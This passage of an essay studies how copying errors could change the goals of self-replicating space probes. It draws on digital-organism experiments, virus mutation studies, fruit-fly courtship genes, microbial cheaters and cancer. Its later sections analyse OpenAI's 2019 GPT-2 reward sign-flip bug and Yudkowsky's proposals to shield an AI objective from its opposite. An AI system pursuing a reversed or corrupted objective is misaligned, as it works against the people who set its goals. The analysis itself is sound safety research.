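The two columns differ because natural selection in small populations is too weak to reliably remove slightly harmful mutations. These populations lose fitness until they reach designs for which such mutations are uncommon.

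The outcome also depends on how much a program does besides copying itself. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2017), in *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism*, studied programs of 100 instructions in a world with nine logic operations. A program may perform any combination of the nine, including none, which gives 512 repertoires. They collected 1,000 programs with each repertoire and sorted their single mutants into those that no longer reproduced, those that reproduced with the same repertoire, and those that reproduced with a different one.

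Programs with more complex repertoires had more mutants that could not reproduce, more that reproduced but computed something different, and fewer whose repertoire stayed the same. Fortuna and colleagues traced this loss of robustness to how much code each operation needs. When they deleted instructions one at a time for as long as a program kept its abilities, programs with harder operations ended up longer. A complex program of 100 instructions therefore has fewer that can change without effect.

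The mutants that reproduce with a different repertoire resemble von Neumann's fertile machines with a modified device, D′. Many have lost an operation, as a probe might stop surveying planets but continue to multiply. For 90% of pairs of repertoires, a mutation was more likely to lead from the more complex one to the simpler one than the reverse. Some mutants gained an operation, and this happened more readily in complex programs. A single random change can therefore give a replicator a new ability without stopping it from reproducing.

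### Programs that evolve to tolerate mutations

These measurements come from programs with a long history of mutation, which can make them more robust to further mutation. Wilke and Adami (2003) explain why in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, using two imaginary lines of replicators that copy at the same speed. One mutation in ten is neutral in line A and one in five is neutral in line B, and the rest are lethal. If half of all offspring carry a mutation, 55% of A's offspring are viable and 60% of B's, so B grows about 10% faster. If every offspring carries a mutation, B grows twice as fast.

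In general, a line's growth rate is

σ × Q

where σ is the speed at which its members copy themselves and Q is the share of offspring that are viable. A slow but robust line can therefore beat a fast, fragile one when mutations are frequent. Wilke and Adami describe an experiment that confirmed this with 12 pairs of evolved strains. One strain in each pair had evolved under a low mutation rate and the other under a high one. The first always copied at least 50% faster when there were no mutations, and in two pairs more than ten times faster. It won every contest at low mutation rates and lost every contest at high ones. Biologists call this effect "survival of the flattest", because the winner sits on a low, broad peak of fitness where a small step does little harm.

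Evolved programs can differ greatly in their robustness to mutation. Elena and Sanjuán (2008), in *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms*, compared the most fragile and most robust of 62 evolved Avida programs. In the fragile one, 89% of single mutations were harmful or lethal, 10% were neutral and 0.5% were beneficial. In the robust one, the shares were 57%, 40% and 3.3%. The two programs had similar fitness and came from populations of the same size, but the robust one had evolved at ten times the mutation rate. Edlund and Adami, in *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, also observed programs adapting to a high mutation rate, and in many cases up to 30% of mutations became neutral.

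A probe's blueprint would not become more robust in this way, so it would have only the robustness its engineers happened to give it. With a one-in-a-million chance of an error per copy, line B in the example would outgrow line A by only one part in ten million per generation, which would make no difference over the few dozen generations that Ellery expects.

Hasegawa (2015), in *On the Evolution of Genotype-Phenotype Mapping*, studied a hand-designed Avida program that followed von Neumann's plan. Most of its single mutants were infertile, so its v was below one half, lower than for the evolved programs of LaBar and Adami. When Hasegawa let the design evolve, it quickly degenerated into a plain self-copier, which duplicates its code directly instead of building from a description. As with Ray's parasites, the descendants still reproduced, but by a different method.

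### Rare overall but common nearby

Ray's argument about brittleness began with the rarity of working programs among all possible ones. C G and colleagues measured this rarity for the shortest replicators in Avida by testing every program of eight instructions. With 26 choices for each instruction, there are 26⁸ such programs, or about 209 billion, and 914 of them could reproduce, about one in 228 million. (Their discussion gives the total as 2.8 × 10¹¹ instead of 2.09 × 10¹¹, apparently by mistake.) No program of seven instructions could reproduce.

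*Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (2021) reports a complete search of the nine-instruction programs. A complete search is impossible for longer programs, so *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) and Fortuna and colleagues report tests of random samples.

| Instructions | Programs tested | Replicators found | Replicators per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
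| 8 | All 209 billion | 914 | 4.4 |
| 9 | All 5.4 trillion | 36,171 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 1 billion at random | 58 | 58 |
| 30 | 1 billion at random | 106 | 106 |
| 100 | 1.5 billion at random | 1,000 | About 660 |

At every length tested, a random program will almost certainly fail to copy itself. Replicators are more common among longer programs, but many of these longer replicators copy themselves inaccurately. Those with 15 or 30 instructions could not make exact copies even when the experimenters switched mutation off, and most produced shorter offspring.

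A mutant of a working program is much more likely to replicate than a random program, because replicators cluster together. Of the 914 shortest replicators, which have eight instructions, 894 can be turned into at least one other replicator by changing a single instruction. Each eight-instruction program has 200 single mutants, so even one replicator among them is a share of 0.5%, more than a million times the share among all programs of that length. About 87% of nine-instruction replicators belong to four networks of replicators linked by single changes. In the longer programs that LaBar and Adami tested, about 65% of single mutants could reproduce.

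A simple model shows how both figures can be true of the same program. Suppose a program has 50 instructions, of which 17 must be exactly right and the other 33 can be anything. A random program has a one in 26¹⁷ chance, or about one in 10²⁴, of getting all 17 right. But a single random change to a working program has a 66% chance of hitting one of the 33 free instructions and doing no harm. Real replicators are far more common than in this model, partly because the necessary instructions can be arranged in many ways, but the same reasoning applies. A mutant with one change still matches the working program in 49 places, while a random program of the same length matches it in about two on average.

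This undermines Ray's argument that mutants will almost certainly fail because working programs are rare, along with any similar argument about probes. A copying error alters a blueprint that already works, whereas a blueprint written at random would certainly not produce a working probe. Whether the altered blueprint still works depends on how much of it must be exactly right, which varies by design.

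Avida's designers, like Ray, wanted a language that could evolve, so Avida doesn't prove that ordinary machine code tolerates random errors. Schulte and colleagues found better evidence of this in ordinary assembly code, where a large share of edits were neutral, although those programs did not have to copy themselves.

### Copying without a separate goal

Tierra and Avida programs have no goal code apart from the code that copies them. The logic operations in Avida are not aims in the sense that matters for a probe, because a program that performs AND does not look for opportunities to do so or try another method when the first one fails. The rules of the simulated world set the reward for each operation, so a mutation in the program can't change it. A mutant that performs OR instead behaves differently, but its code still doesn't represent the result as a goal.

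The figure of 0.65 is therefore an average over whole programs, which consist largely of copying code and spare instructions. The estimate for probes requires v for errors in goal code. This v should be higher if the goals are separate from the copying machinery than if the two share code.

Selection in these systems also favours only what increases the number of copies. An Avida mutant that spends time on an unrewarded calculation copies itself more slowly, and its faster relatives usually displace it. A probe with an equally wasteful new aim would have no such competitors if it reached a new star alone, until other probes arrived.

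## Mutations in viruses, microbes and flies

Living things are a useful check on the figures from self-copying programs, because nobody chose the genetics of a virus or a fly to suit an experiment, whereas Ray and Avida's designers chose their programs' languages. Viruses are the best subjects for measuring how often a mutant survives. But they do little except multiply, so evidence about what a surviving mutant might do differently has to come from animals, social microbes and tumours.

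### Making mutants and racing them

Biologists call the proportions of new mutations that are lethal, harmful, neutral or beneficial the distribution of fitness effects. *Epimutations* (2026) describes the ideal way to measure it, which is to collect many mutations that arose at random, engineer each one on its own into an organism, and compare the result with the unaltered organism. This is not yet possible for most organisms, but viral genomes are short enough for biologists to build with a chosen mutation.

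Visher, Whitefield and colleagues (2016), in *The Mutational Robustness of Influenza A Virus*, built 128 influenza viruses, each with a single changed letter in its genetic sequence. They put the altered genes into cells and waited for new viruses to appear. If none appeared, either the mutation was lethal or the transfer into the cells could have failed, so they counted a mutation as lethal only after three failures. The unaltered virus never failed in 19 transfers. Even if its true failure rate were one in 19, three accidental failures in a row would happen about once in 7,000 cases.

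They then raced the surviving mutants against the original. They mixed equal amounts of the two, let them infect human lung cells, moved some of the offspring to fresh cells, and repeated this several times. The original carried a few silent changes as a tag, so the two could be told apart. If R₀ is the starting ratio of mutants to originals, the ratio after t transfers is

Rₜ = R₀ × wᵗ

where w is the mutant's relative fitness. One mutant had a fitness of 0.64. Starting from equal numbers, there would be about one such mutant for every six originals after four transfers. Small differences are harder to detect. The tagged original scored 1.02 against an untagged one, although the two should have been equal, so a mutant that scores 1.02 is not necessarily any better.

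### How many mutants survive

The first experiment of this kind was on vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock. Sanjuán, Moya and Elena (2004), in *The Distribution of Fitness Effects Caused by Single-Nucleotide Substitutions in an RNA Virus*, made 91 mutants, 48 with random mutations and 43 with mutations that researchers had already seen. Sardanyés, Simó and colleagues (2014), in *Variability in mutational fitness effects prevents full lethal transitions in large quasispecies*, report that 39.6% of the random mutations were lethal, 29.2% harmful, 27.1% neutral and 4.2% beneficial, which corresponds to 19, 14, 13 and 2 of the 48 mutants.

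Sanjuán later compared five viruses in *Mutational fitness effects in RNA and single-stranded DNA viruses* (2010). Between 20% and 41% of random mutations were lethal, and the rest reduced fitness by 10% to 13% on average. The table shows four of the five viruses, plus influenza. The figures for ΦX174 and Qβ, the two that infect bacteria, come from *The Fitness Effects of Random Mutations in Single-Stranded DNA and RNA Bacteriophages* (Domingo-Calap, Cuevas and Sanjuán, 2009).

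| Virus | Random mutants tested | Lethal | Average loss of fitness among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco etch virus | 66 | 41% | 13% |
| Vesicular stomatitis virus | 48 | 40% | 13% |
| Influenza A | 95 | 32% | 20% |
| Qβ | 42 | 29% | 10% |
| ΦX174 | 45 | 20% | 13% |

By these figures, v for a random mutation in a small virus is between about 0.6 and 0.8, which includes the 0.65 for evolved Avida programs. But the samples are small. In ΦX174, 9 of 45 mutations were lethal, which is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 11% to 34%, so the difference between ΦX174 and Qβ may be due to chance.

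The neutral share is less certain than the lethal share. Visher and colleagues say the vesicular stomatitis experiment showed that over 90% of random mutations reduce fitness, but the lethal and harmful shares above add up to only 69%. Domingo-Calap and colleagues point out that the line between a neutral mutation and a very slightly harmful one is a formality. The estimates of v do not depend on where that line falls.

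Viable mutants can persist in a population even when a large share of mutations are lethal. Sardanyés and colleagues put the measured shares for two viruses into a model, and forms that could still reproduce persisted across most of the range of mutation rates they tried. When they tried a million random combinations of the model's parameters, lethal forms made up 90% or more of the population in fewer than 2% of cases. However, the model keeps the total population constant, so it cannot show a population dying out, which is what doctors hope to achieve with drugs that cause mutations in viruses.

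### Crowded genomes and spare parts

Bacteria tolerate damage much better than viruses. According to Domingo-Calap and colleagues, more than 90% of *E. coli* strains that lack one entire gene are viable, and inserting a piece of DNA at random lowers the bacterium's fitness by 3% on average. In some RNA viruses, whose genes are made of RNA instead of DNA, changing a single letter lowers fitness by nearly 50% on average, with lethal mutations counted as a 100% loss.

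The main reason seems to be that small viruses pack their genes tightly. In the six viruses that Domingo-Calap and colleagues compared, between 91% and 96% of the genome codes for protein. Some stretches code for two proteins at once, many proteins have several functions, and there are hardly any spare genes. Visher and colleagues also think that genome size matters most, because influenza gave much the same results as viruses that store and copy their genes quite differently. Even a silent mutation, which leaves the protein unchanged, can be lethal in an RNA virus, because the RNA strand has functions besides coding for proteins. Cuevas (2012) estimated the chance of this at about 5% per silent mutation.

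Tolerance also varies widely within one virus. In *Mapping mutational fitness effects across the coxsackievirus B3 proteome reveals distinct profiles*, Álvarez-Rodríguez, Velandia-Álvarez and colleagues (2024) tested 42,630 mutations, 98% of all the ways to replace one building block of the virus's proteins with another. In one small protein, 53% of replacements were lethal and only 2% were neutral. These shares are not comparable with those in the table, because the study counted a mutation as lethal if it left less than a quarter of normal fitness, and many of the replacements needed two or three changed letters.

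The virus has two enzymes that cut its newly made protein chain into working parts. The enzyme that makes a single cut tolerated more mutations than any other protein, while the one that makes nine cuts was among the least tolerant. Tolerance would probably vary across a probe's blueprint in a similar way. An offspring limit that only one routine reads is like the enzyme that makes one cut, and a timing routine that every other part relies on is like the enzyme that makes nine. This is another reason not to use an average over the whole blueprint as the value of v for goal code.

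The only beneficial mutations were in the proteins of the virus's outer shell. At five positions, mutations were helpful on average, and all five are places where antibodies attach. The shell's normal form there probably helps the virus evade antibodies but slows its growth, and a dish of cells contains no antibodies. A replicator can therefore benefit from losing a feature that slows its growth and has no use in its present surroundings.

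Backup copies can hide damage, but not always. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) describes an experiment in which bacteria with two copies of a gene tolerated more mutations than bacteria with one. But in a protein that works in groups of four, about 6% of harmful mutations also disrupted the protein made by the good copy. Backup computers that exchange data could disrupt each other in the same way.

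Organisms may also tolerate mutations partly because their ancestors mutated often, which favours robust lines, as it did in Avida. A newly designed machine has no such history. But RNA viruses mutate more often than almost any other natural replicator and are still fragile, so this history seems to matter less than how compact the genome is. A probe's blueprint would not have to be compact, and engineers would add backups, so I expect a probe to resemble a bacterium more than a virus. That would raise v but not necessarily v × d, because many of the extra survivors would be neutral mutants that kept the old aim.

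A long history of adaptation also uses up beneficial mutations. Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, removed DNA repair genes from *E. coli* to change which kinds of mutation it produces. Normally about 54% of its single-letter changes are transitions, swaps between chemically similar letters. Strains that produced even more transitions had up to ten times fewer beneficial mutations than strains that mostly produced the rarer kind. Most of the common mutations have probably already occurred in the species, and selection has kept the useful ones. A new probe would have no such history, so errors that increase its reproduction might still be common, as they were for the offspring limit.

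### The fruitless gene

Fitness measures how fast a mutant multiplies, but doesn't show how its behaviour has changed. The best-known example of a gene that affects behaviour is in the fruit fly. Male flies court in a fixed order. They turn towards a female, follow her, tap her with a foreleg, hold out one wing and vibrate it to make a song, lick her, and finally curl the abdomen to mate. Males do this without practice or example, and females don't do it at all.

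Both sexes have the gene, which is called *fruitless*. To use a gene, a cell makes an RNA copy, then cuts out some parts and joins the rest, a step called splicing. In females, a protein called Transformer attaches to the *fruitless* RNA and moves one of the cuts about 1,600 letters further along. The extra stretch left in the RNA contains a stop signal, so the cell gets no working protein from it. Males have no working Transformer, so their cells cut at the earlier place and make a protein called FruM, which turns other genes up or down in about 2,000 nerve cells, roughly 2% of the total.

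In *fruitless splicing specifies male courtship behavior in Drosophila*, Demir and Dickson (2005) altered the fruitless gene so that flies spliced it into only the male form or only the female form, whatever their sex. Males with the female form hardly courted at all. Females with the male form courted other females, following them, tapping them and holding out a wing, although their bodies were otherwise female. They also courted males engineered to give off female scents, so their behaviour had a definite target. In one version of the experiment, Demir and Dickson only deleted the stretch of the gene where Transformer attaches, and this was enough to produce the complex, well-directed courtship in females.

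This was possible because females already carry what the behaviour requires. In *Sex-specific control and tuning of the pattern generator for courtship song in Drosophila*, Clyne and Miesenböck (2008) used light to activate the nerve cells in which *fruitless* is active. Ordinary females then vibrated a wing and produced a song, though an abnormal one. Other parts of the male system form only if FruM is present during development. In *Fruitless specifies sexually dimorphic neural circuitry in the Drosophila brain*, Kimura, Ote and colleagues (2005) found a cluster of nerve cells that has 30 cells in males but only five in females, because the rest die without FruM. So the switch partly selects among finished circuits and partly determines which circuits the fly builds, but every female's genome contains the instructions for building them. The switch's effect on development is closer to that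 of a copying error in a probe's blueprint, which also takes effect during construction.

A normal male song depends on another gene, *doublesex*, as well as on FruM, and females with the male form of *fruitless* do not sing properly. Other changes to *fruitless* give messier results. The mutation that gave the gene its name, which Kulbir Gill reported in 1963, both redirects and impairs males, so that they court both sexes and usually fail to mate with either.

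Demir and Dickson knew exactly what to change, so their experiment does not show how often a random error would do the same. But a less precise change can have an even larger effect. In 1945 the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant described a mutation in the gene for Transformer. Genetic females that inherit it from both parents look and court like males. The mutation stops the Transformer protein from working, which many different errors could do. Errors rarely produce one particular new value, but they are much more likely to disable whatever holds a behaviour back, and the behaviour released can be as well organised as any other. The predators that Chen and colleagues imagined could arise in this way if an error disabled the rule that stops a probe from mining its own kind.

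None of these flies would replicate well. Sturtevant's are sterile, and the females that Demir and Dickson altered mated less readily and laid few eggs. A fly reproduces through the behaviour that changed, so if v means making working copies, it is close to zero even though the fly is healthy. A probe would be different if its mission were separate from its copying machinery, as device D is in von Neumann's scheme.

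### Microbes that stop contributing

Some microbes cooperate, and mutants that stop cooperating can reproduce very well. *Dictyostelium discoideum* is an amoeba that lives alone in the soil and eats bacteria. When food runs out, thousands of amoebae gather and form a stalk with a ball of spores on top. About a fifth of them die to make the stalk, which lifts the spores to where passing animals can carry them away. A mutant that avoids the stalk and becomes a spore leaves more descendants. Biologists call such mutants cheaters.

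Santorelli, Thompson and colleagues (2008), in *Facultative cheater mutants reveal the genetic complexity of cooperation in social amoebae*, disabled genes in many amoebae by inserting DNA at random into their genomes. They mixed the mutants and put them through repeated rounds of feeding, starvation and spore formation, so that cheaters became more common. They found cheating mutations in well over 100 genes, or about 1% of the amoeba's roughly 12,500. Disabling any one of many different genes can therefore produce a cheater, but the experiment doesn't measure what share of random mutants cheat, because it selected for cheaters.

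Many of these cheaters formed ordinary stalks and spores among their own kind and took more than their share only in mixed groups. Growing each strain separately would not have revealed the cheating. By contrast, Ray's 45-instruction parasite looked dead when tested alone.

The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases enzymes that digest protein outside the cell, which also feeds its neighbours. It does this only when chemical signals show that many others are nearby. Sandoz, Mitzimberg and Schuster (2007), in *Social cheating in Pseudomonas aeruginosa quorum sensing*, grew it on food that it could use only with these enzymes. Mutants with a broken receptor for the signal arose and spread, living on what the others digested. These cheaters grew poorly alone, so their success depended on bacteria that still made the enzymes. In another social bacterium, *Myxococcus xanthus*, some cheaters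 became so common in mixed populations that the populations collapsed (Fiegna and Velicer, 2003, *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*).

A cheater keeps feeding and dividing as its ancestors did but stops contributing to the group. Unlike the courting females, it does not acquire a new target. Whether this counts as a changed goal depends on how much whoever is judging valued the contribution. A survey probe that kept copying itself but stopped sending its findings home would have lost only one function, the one it was built to perform.

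### Cells that stop serving the body

Cancer comes closer to the mutant that Sagan and Newman feared. The body's cells divide in response to signals from other cells, and many destroy themselves if they are damaged or out of place. A cancer cell escapes these controls but keeps most of its abilities. It can take in food, copy its DNA, trigger the growth of new blood vessels with signals that normally help wounds to heal, and move through tissue using a programme that embryonic cells use to migrate. As in the fly, the behaviour is organised because the instructions for it already existed.

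In 1982, biologists identified one of the first known cancer mutations, a single changed letter in the *HRAS* gene in cells from a bladder tumour. The gene's protein is a switch that stays on while it holds a small molecule called GTP and turns off by splitting that molecule. The mutation makes the protein bad at splitting GTP, so it stays on and keeps signalling the cell to grow and divide. This is the closest parallel in biology that I know of to a flipped bit in an offspring limit.

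But one such error is rarely enough to cause a tumour. Martincorena, Raine and colleagues estimated in *Universal patterns of selection in cancer and somatic tissues* (2017) that tumours carry an average of about four protein-changing mutations that helped them grow, with fewer than one in some cancers and more than ten in others. If a given DNA letter changes in roughly one of every billion cell divisions, Wiley's figure of 10¹⁶ divisions means that the *HRAS* mutation arises around ten million times in a lifetime. Hardly any of those cells become tumours. The body's separate safeguards therefore account for much of the low cancer rate that Wiley relied on, and a probe would share that rate only if it had safeguards of its own.

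Separate safeguards would work even better in a machine that copies accurately. In the invented blueprint, a particular bit flips in one of every 10¹⁵ copies. Suppose a probe runs away only if two particular bits flip, and the first flips early enough to leave 3.5 billion descendants, like the fourth-generation mutant in the discussion of Ellery's probes. The chance that the second flips among those descendants is about 3.5 in a million. This calculation assumes that no single error can remove both safeguards, an assumption that failed for the single label in Ray's ancestor.

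Mutations that change how cells compete are much more common than cancer. *Clonal dynamics and somatic evolution of haematopoiesis in mouse* (2025) estimates that about 12% of protein-changing mutations in the blood-forming cells of mice are not neutral. This figure concerns the growth of groups of related cells, most of which never become tumours, so it doesn't measure how often a cell stops serving the body.

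A few cancers have outlived the body they arose in. One spreads between dogs as living cells when they mate. Baez-Ortega, Gori and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Somatic evolution and global expansion of an ancient transmissible cancer lineage* that it began in a single dog between 4,000 and 8,500 years ago. Its cells descend from cells that served that dog's body, and they now live as a parasite in dogs worldwide. Most tumours die with their host, partly because they have no way to reach another animal and partly because that animal's immune system would reject them.

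### Organisms have no written goal

A fair objection is that none of this is about goals. No gene contains the instruction to court females or to serve the body. Natural selection kept the genes that left more copies, and we describe the result as having purposes. On this view, organisms have no aims for a mutation to change, so it can change only their behaviour.

I think this is correct about amoebae and cancer cells, but it matters less for probes than it seems to. Some machines, such as Ellery and Eiben's replicator with its fixed network weights, would have no written aim either. Shah and colleagues' test also depends only on what a system does and can still do. The courting females come close to passing it, because they keep most of a female's body and senses and use them to pursue what a male pursues.

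A more serious problem is that selection had refined both of the behaviours that *fruitless* switches between long before the mutation occurred. Male courtship works because, for millions of years, males that courted badly left few offspring. A probe has no such ancestors, so an error could not switch on an effective routine for attacking its makers unless somebody had written one.

However, engineers do write routines that would be dangerous if used at the wrong time or on the wrong target. A probe would need to break up asteroids, and it might also dismantle worn-out probes for parts, push debris out of its way and return to an earlier site for supplies. Each routine would be well tested, and a small piece of code would decide when to use it and on what. For example, the dismantling routine might run on any probe marked as worn out. If an error made every probe pass that check, the mutant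 would dismantle healthy probes as competently as it was meant to dismantle worn-out ones. Like the loss of Transformer, this only requires an existing part to stop working.

The comparison also suggests that a machine built from fixed routines can acquire only the aims those routines allow, so its designers could in principle list them and look for the dangerous ones. They could not make such a list for a machine with a general planner, because the planner works out how to reach a target from its description. A wrong description can therefore produce organised behaviour that no engineer wrote and no ancestor practised.

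## The reward sign error at OpenAI

In 2019 a programming mistake at OpenAI gave a learning system the wrong target, and the system learned to produce fluent text that met it. The company was training GPT-2, a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the project and, in one paragraph near the end, the mistake.

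### The text that raters had to reject

GPT-2 had already learned from web pages to write passable English. Ziegler and colleagues wanted it to write cheerfully. They gave it short excerpts from books and had it continue each one for a sentence or so. Paid raters looked at four continuations at a time and picked the most positive and happy. A second network, the reward model, learned from these choices to give higher scores to the kind of continuation that raters tended to pick. GPT-2 then generated about two million continuations, and training adjusted its weights to raise its score. When this worked as intended, raters preferred the trained model's text to the original's 88% of the time.

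Raters were instructed to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, and not to choose it even if it was cheerful.

Then someone accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while reorganising the code. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the excerpt it was continuing. The researchers were asleep while it trained and found out when the run had finished. They were struck that the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

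The output was maximally bad only by the standard learned from the raters, which was rough. Two raters picked the same continuation out of four just 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. The ban on explicit text was probably one of the clearest signals in the data. Without it, the model trained with the sign error might have written gloomy fiction instead of explicit text.

### The training objective

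GPT-2 was not trained on the reward model's score alone. For each continuation, the quantity it learned to maximise was

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

- r is the reward model's score.
- π is the probability that the model in training gives to that continuation.
- ρ is the probability that the original GPT-2 gives to it.
- β sets how much the second term counts.

The average of log(π/ρ) over the new model's output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the original. It is zero if the two are identical and grows as the new model produces more text that the original would hardly ever produce. Subtracting it penalises the new model for drifting from ordinary language.

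The penalty is needed because a reward model can easily give high scores to nonsense. Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty in a test that used an automatic scorer in place of the raters. The model then responded to three unrelated excerpts with the same string, which began "! These These These sound flowed instantly". The scorer rated such output as 99.97% likely to be positive.

### Reversing the signs

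Either or both terms can have the wrong sign. As long as the penalty is intact, the best possible model writes each text with a probability proportional to ρ × e^(r/β), which shifts the original model's probabilities towards high-scoring texts. Reversing r changes this to ρ × e^(−r/β), which shifts them towards low-scoring texts. The text stays fluent because ρ is still a factor, and ρ is tiny for gibberish.

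Reversing the penalty removes this protection. The model now gets more reward the further it moves from the original, so it does best by putting all its probability on a single text, the one with the highest r + β log(1/ρ). If r is reversed too, the best text is the one with the highest −r + β log(1/ρ). In both cases, the second term rewards improbable text, and random strings are far more improbable than anything a person would write.

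The table applies these formulas to four possible continuations, using invented probabilities and scores and β = 1/4. The last three columns show how often the ideal model would write each one.

| Continuation | Probability in the original model | Score r | Intended objective | Only r reversed | Penalty reversed, with or without r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 79.9% | 0 | 7% | 0.5% | 0% |
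| Cheerful | 20% | 1 | 93% | 0.002% | 0% |
| Explicit | 0.1% | −3 | Almost 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| A string of random words | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 0 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 100% |

With only the penalty reversed, the random string scores about 29 and the cheerful text 1.4. With both terms reversed, the random string still scores about 29, and the explicit text scores 4.7. Real training might settle on some other nonsense, but little in the reward would keep the model near normal English. In the sentiment task, the program automatically raised β by up to 2% per step whenever the model had drifted further than intended. With the penalty reversed, each increase would have driven the model further away.

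### A puzzling sentence

Ziegler and colleagues write that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text, but that the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. If "the reward" means r, this explanation is backwards, because flipping r alone gives fluent text, while flipping the penalty as well gives gibberish.

The explanation works if "the reward" means R, the whole quantity. Reversing R reverses both terms, which would usually produce nonsense. If the bug also reversed the penalty separately, the penalty was reversed twice and ended up with its original sign:

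−r − β log(π/ρ)

This is the case in which only r is reversed, and it matches what the model did. Neither the paper nor OpenAI's own summary, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), spells out the double reversal. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd* (2024), a video script by Jai and Writer, does. It suggests that a programmer may have deleted a single minus sign in code used for both the penalty and the combined reward, but adds that OpenAI has never published the details.

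A simpler mistake than the double reversal could have had much the same effect, so such an outcome doesn't require a freak coincidence. Reversing r before it enters the formula leaves the penalty unchanged. This could happen, for example, in training the reward model. The paper gives that model's loss, which training is supposed to minimise, as the average log probability of the raters' choices, but mistakenly leaves out the minus sign. A reward model trained with the printed formula would learn to give low scores to the text that raters preferred. The real program evidently had the sign right, since the cheerful models worked.

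Many other sign errors would reverse both terms, for example one that makes the learning algorithm minimise R instead of maximising it. The model would then produce gibberish, and a researcher would fix the error and probably never mention it. OpenAI's error became famous because its outcome was unusual, so we can't use it to estimate how often sign errors have such outcomes.

### A random error in the same place

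A programmer made this error, and programmers' mistakes differ from copying errors. Edited code has to be a valid program before anyone can run it, and a minus sign is easy for a programmer to misplace. A random bit flip is unlikely to hit that one symbol.

Suppose the objective multiplies r by a stored weight of 1, and the weight is a standard 32-bit floating-point number. If the sign bit flips, the weight becomes −1 and the model learns the opposite of what its designers wanted. Another 23 bits hold the number's digits, and flipping any one of them raises the weight by at most half. The remaining eight bits set its scale. Flipping any one of seven of these divides the weight by between 2 and 2⁶⁴, which leaves the trained model closer to the original GPT-2. Flipping the eighth makes the weight infinite and almost certainly ruins the training.

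Only one flip in 32 therefore reverses the aim. For the eight-bit offspring limit, six or seven flips in eight changed the goal, depending on how strictly we define a change. Both are numbers that directly set an aim, so v × d can differ by a factor of more than 20 even among errors in such numbers.

### Errors before and after training

The error was already in the code when training began, so the whole run adapted GPT-2's skill to the reversed aim. Even if explicit text was rare in its continuations at first, two million rounds of training gave it many chances to appear and be reinforced.

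Reversing a sign in the reward after training would not change GPT-2's behaviour, because GPT-2 doesn't use the reward model when it generates text. An error in the trained weights could change its behaviour, but no further training would follow to make the new behaviour competent.

An error in goal code can change a machine's behavior without any training if the machine uses that code each time it acts. Ziegler and colleagues describe a procedure that could be used this way, although they used it only to estimate how well an ideal model would score. It draws a large number of continuations from the original model and reweights them by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is a constant. If a program wrote its text this way and an error reversed the sign of r, its next text would come from the low-scoring end of the batch. The text would still be fluent, because it would come from the original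 model, which the error doesn't change. The sorting routine that produced descending lists after its comparison was reversed also used its objective as it ran.

However, such a program can only choose from the original model's outputs. In the example above, explicit text makes up one continuation in 1,000, so only about 10% of batches of 100 would contain any. The reversed program would usually have to pick the dullest text in the batch instead. Training can move a model much further from its original behavior, and a good planner could search more widely than either.

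This means it matters what self-replicating probes copy. If the blueprint contains a reward and a learning program instead of finished weights, so that each new probe can learn to mine whatever it finds at its star, an error in copying the reward occurs before training, as the error at OpenAI did. In a probe that keeps learning throughout its life, an error in the reward also occurs before further training.

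A reversed reward can also prevent learning. In online discussions of the incident, some researchers have pointed out that a learner often depends on its reward for competence as well as for goals. For example, many systems receive a bonus for trying new actions, and reversing it would leave them stuck with whatever they did first. A system trained from scratch on a reversed reward may never become good at anything. GPT-2 was unusually likely to stay competent under a reversed reward because it could already write, and because the penalty that kept it fluent ended up with the right sign.

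### Keeping an objective away from its opposite

Two years before the incident was published, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about errors like this in a far more powerful machine. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) uses "hyperexistential risk" for any outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. If an AI contained an exact description of human values, V, and tried to maximise it, changing one sign would make it maximise −V and seek out the worst outcomes that people can conceive of. Yudkowsky argues that designers should keep a machine's design far from any that would do this, even if they think the error very unlikely.

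One seemingly obvious way to do this is to give the AI the objective

U = V + W

where W says that the worst possible event is something arbitrary and harmless in itself, such as the existence of a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. If a cosmic ray then reverses the sign of U, the AI fills the universe with those pieces of paper. Everyone presumably still dies, but nobody suffers a worse fate.

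Participants in later forum discussions objected that the error might reverse V alone. Some invented scores show the difference:

| Outcome | V | W | U = V + W | U reversed | Only V reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flourish | 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 | −100 |
| Marked paper fills the universe | −50 | −1,000 | −1,050 | 1,050 | −950 |
| A fate worse than death | −100 | 0 | −100 | 100 | 100 |

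When the whole of U is reversed, the paper scores highest and acts as a decoy, but when only V is reversed, the machine still avoids the paper and pursues the fate worse than death. The objection is strong because OpenAI's error also reversed one term of a sum and left the other unchanged.

Designers could instead train the part that computes V to give the paper a low score as well, so that a flip in its output would reverse both. Another idea from the discussions replaces the sum with a product. Let U lie between 0 and 1, let X be some trivial feature of the world that the machine can set to 1 or −1, and have the machine maximise X × U. If an error reverses the product, the machine sets X to −1 and still makes U as large as possible. Reversing either factor has the same effect, so this design survives some errors that defeat W. But it fails if an error turns U into 1 − U earlier, while the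 machine is computing U. A reward model that had learned its raters' choices backwards would cause a similar error.

Yudkowsky rejected the simple version of W for a different reason. An intelligent machine would realise that nobody would make the paper if it were not specified in W, so it would leave W out of any successor it designed. He suggested basing W instead on an event that people don't care about but that would happen at some point anyway, with a weight small enough that the machine spends little effort on preventing it. The risk of W being left out matters less for probes that copy a blueprint without redesigning it, because they would pass W on unchanged.

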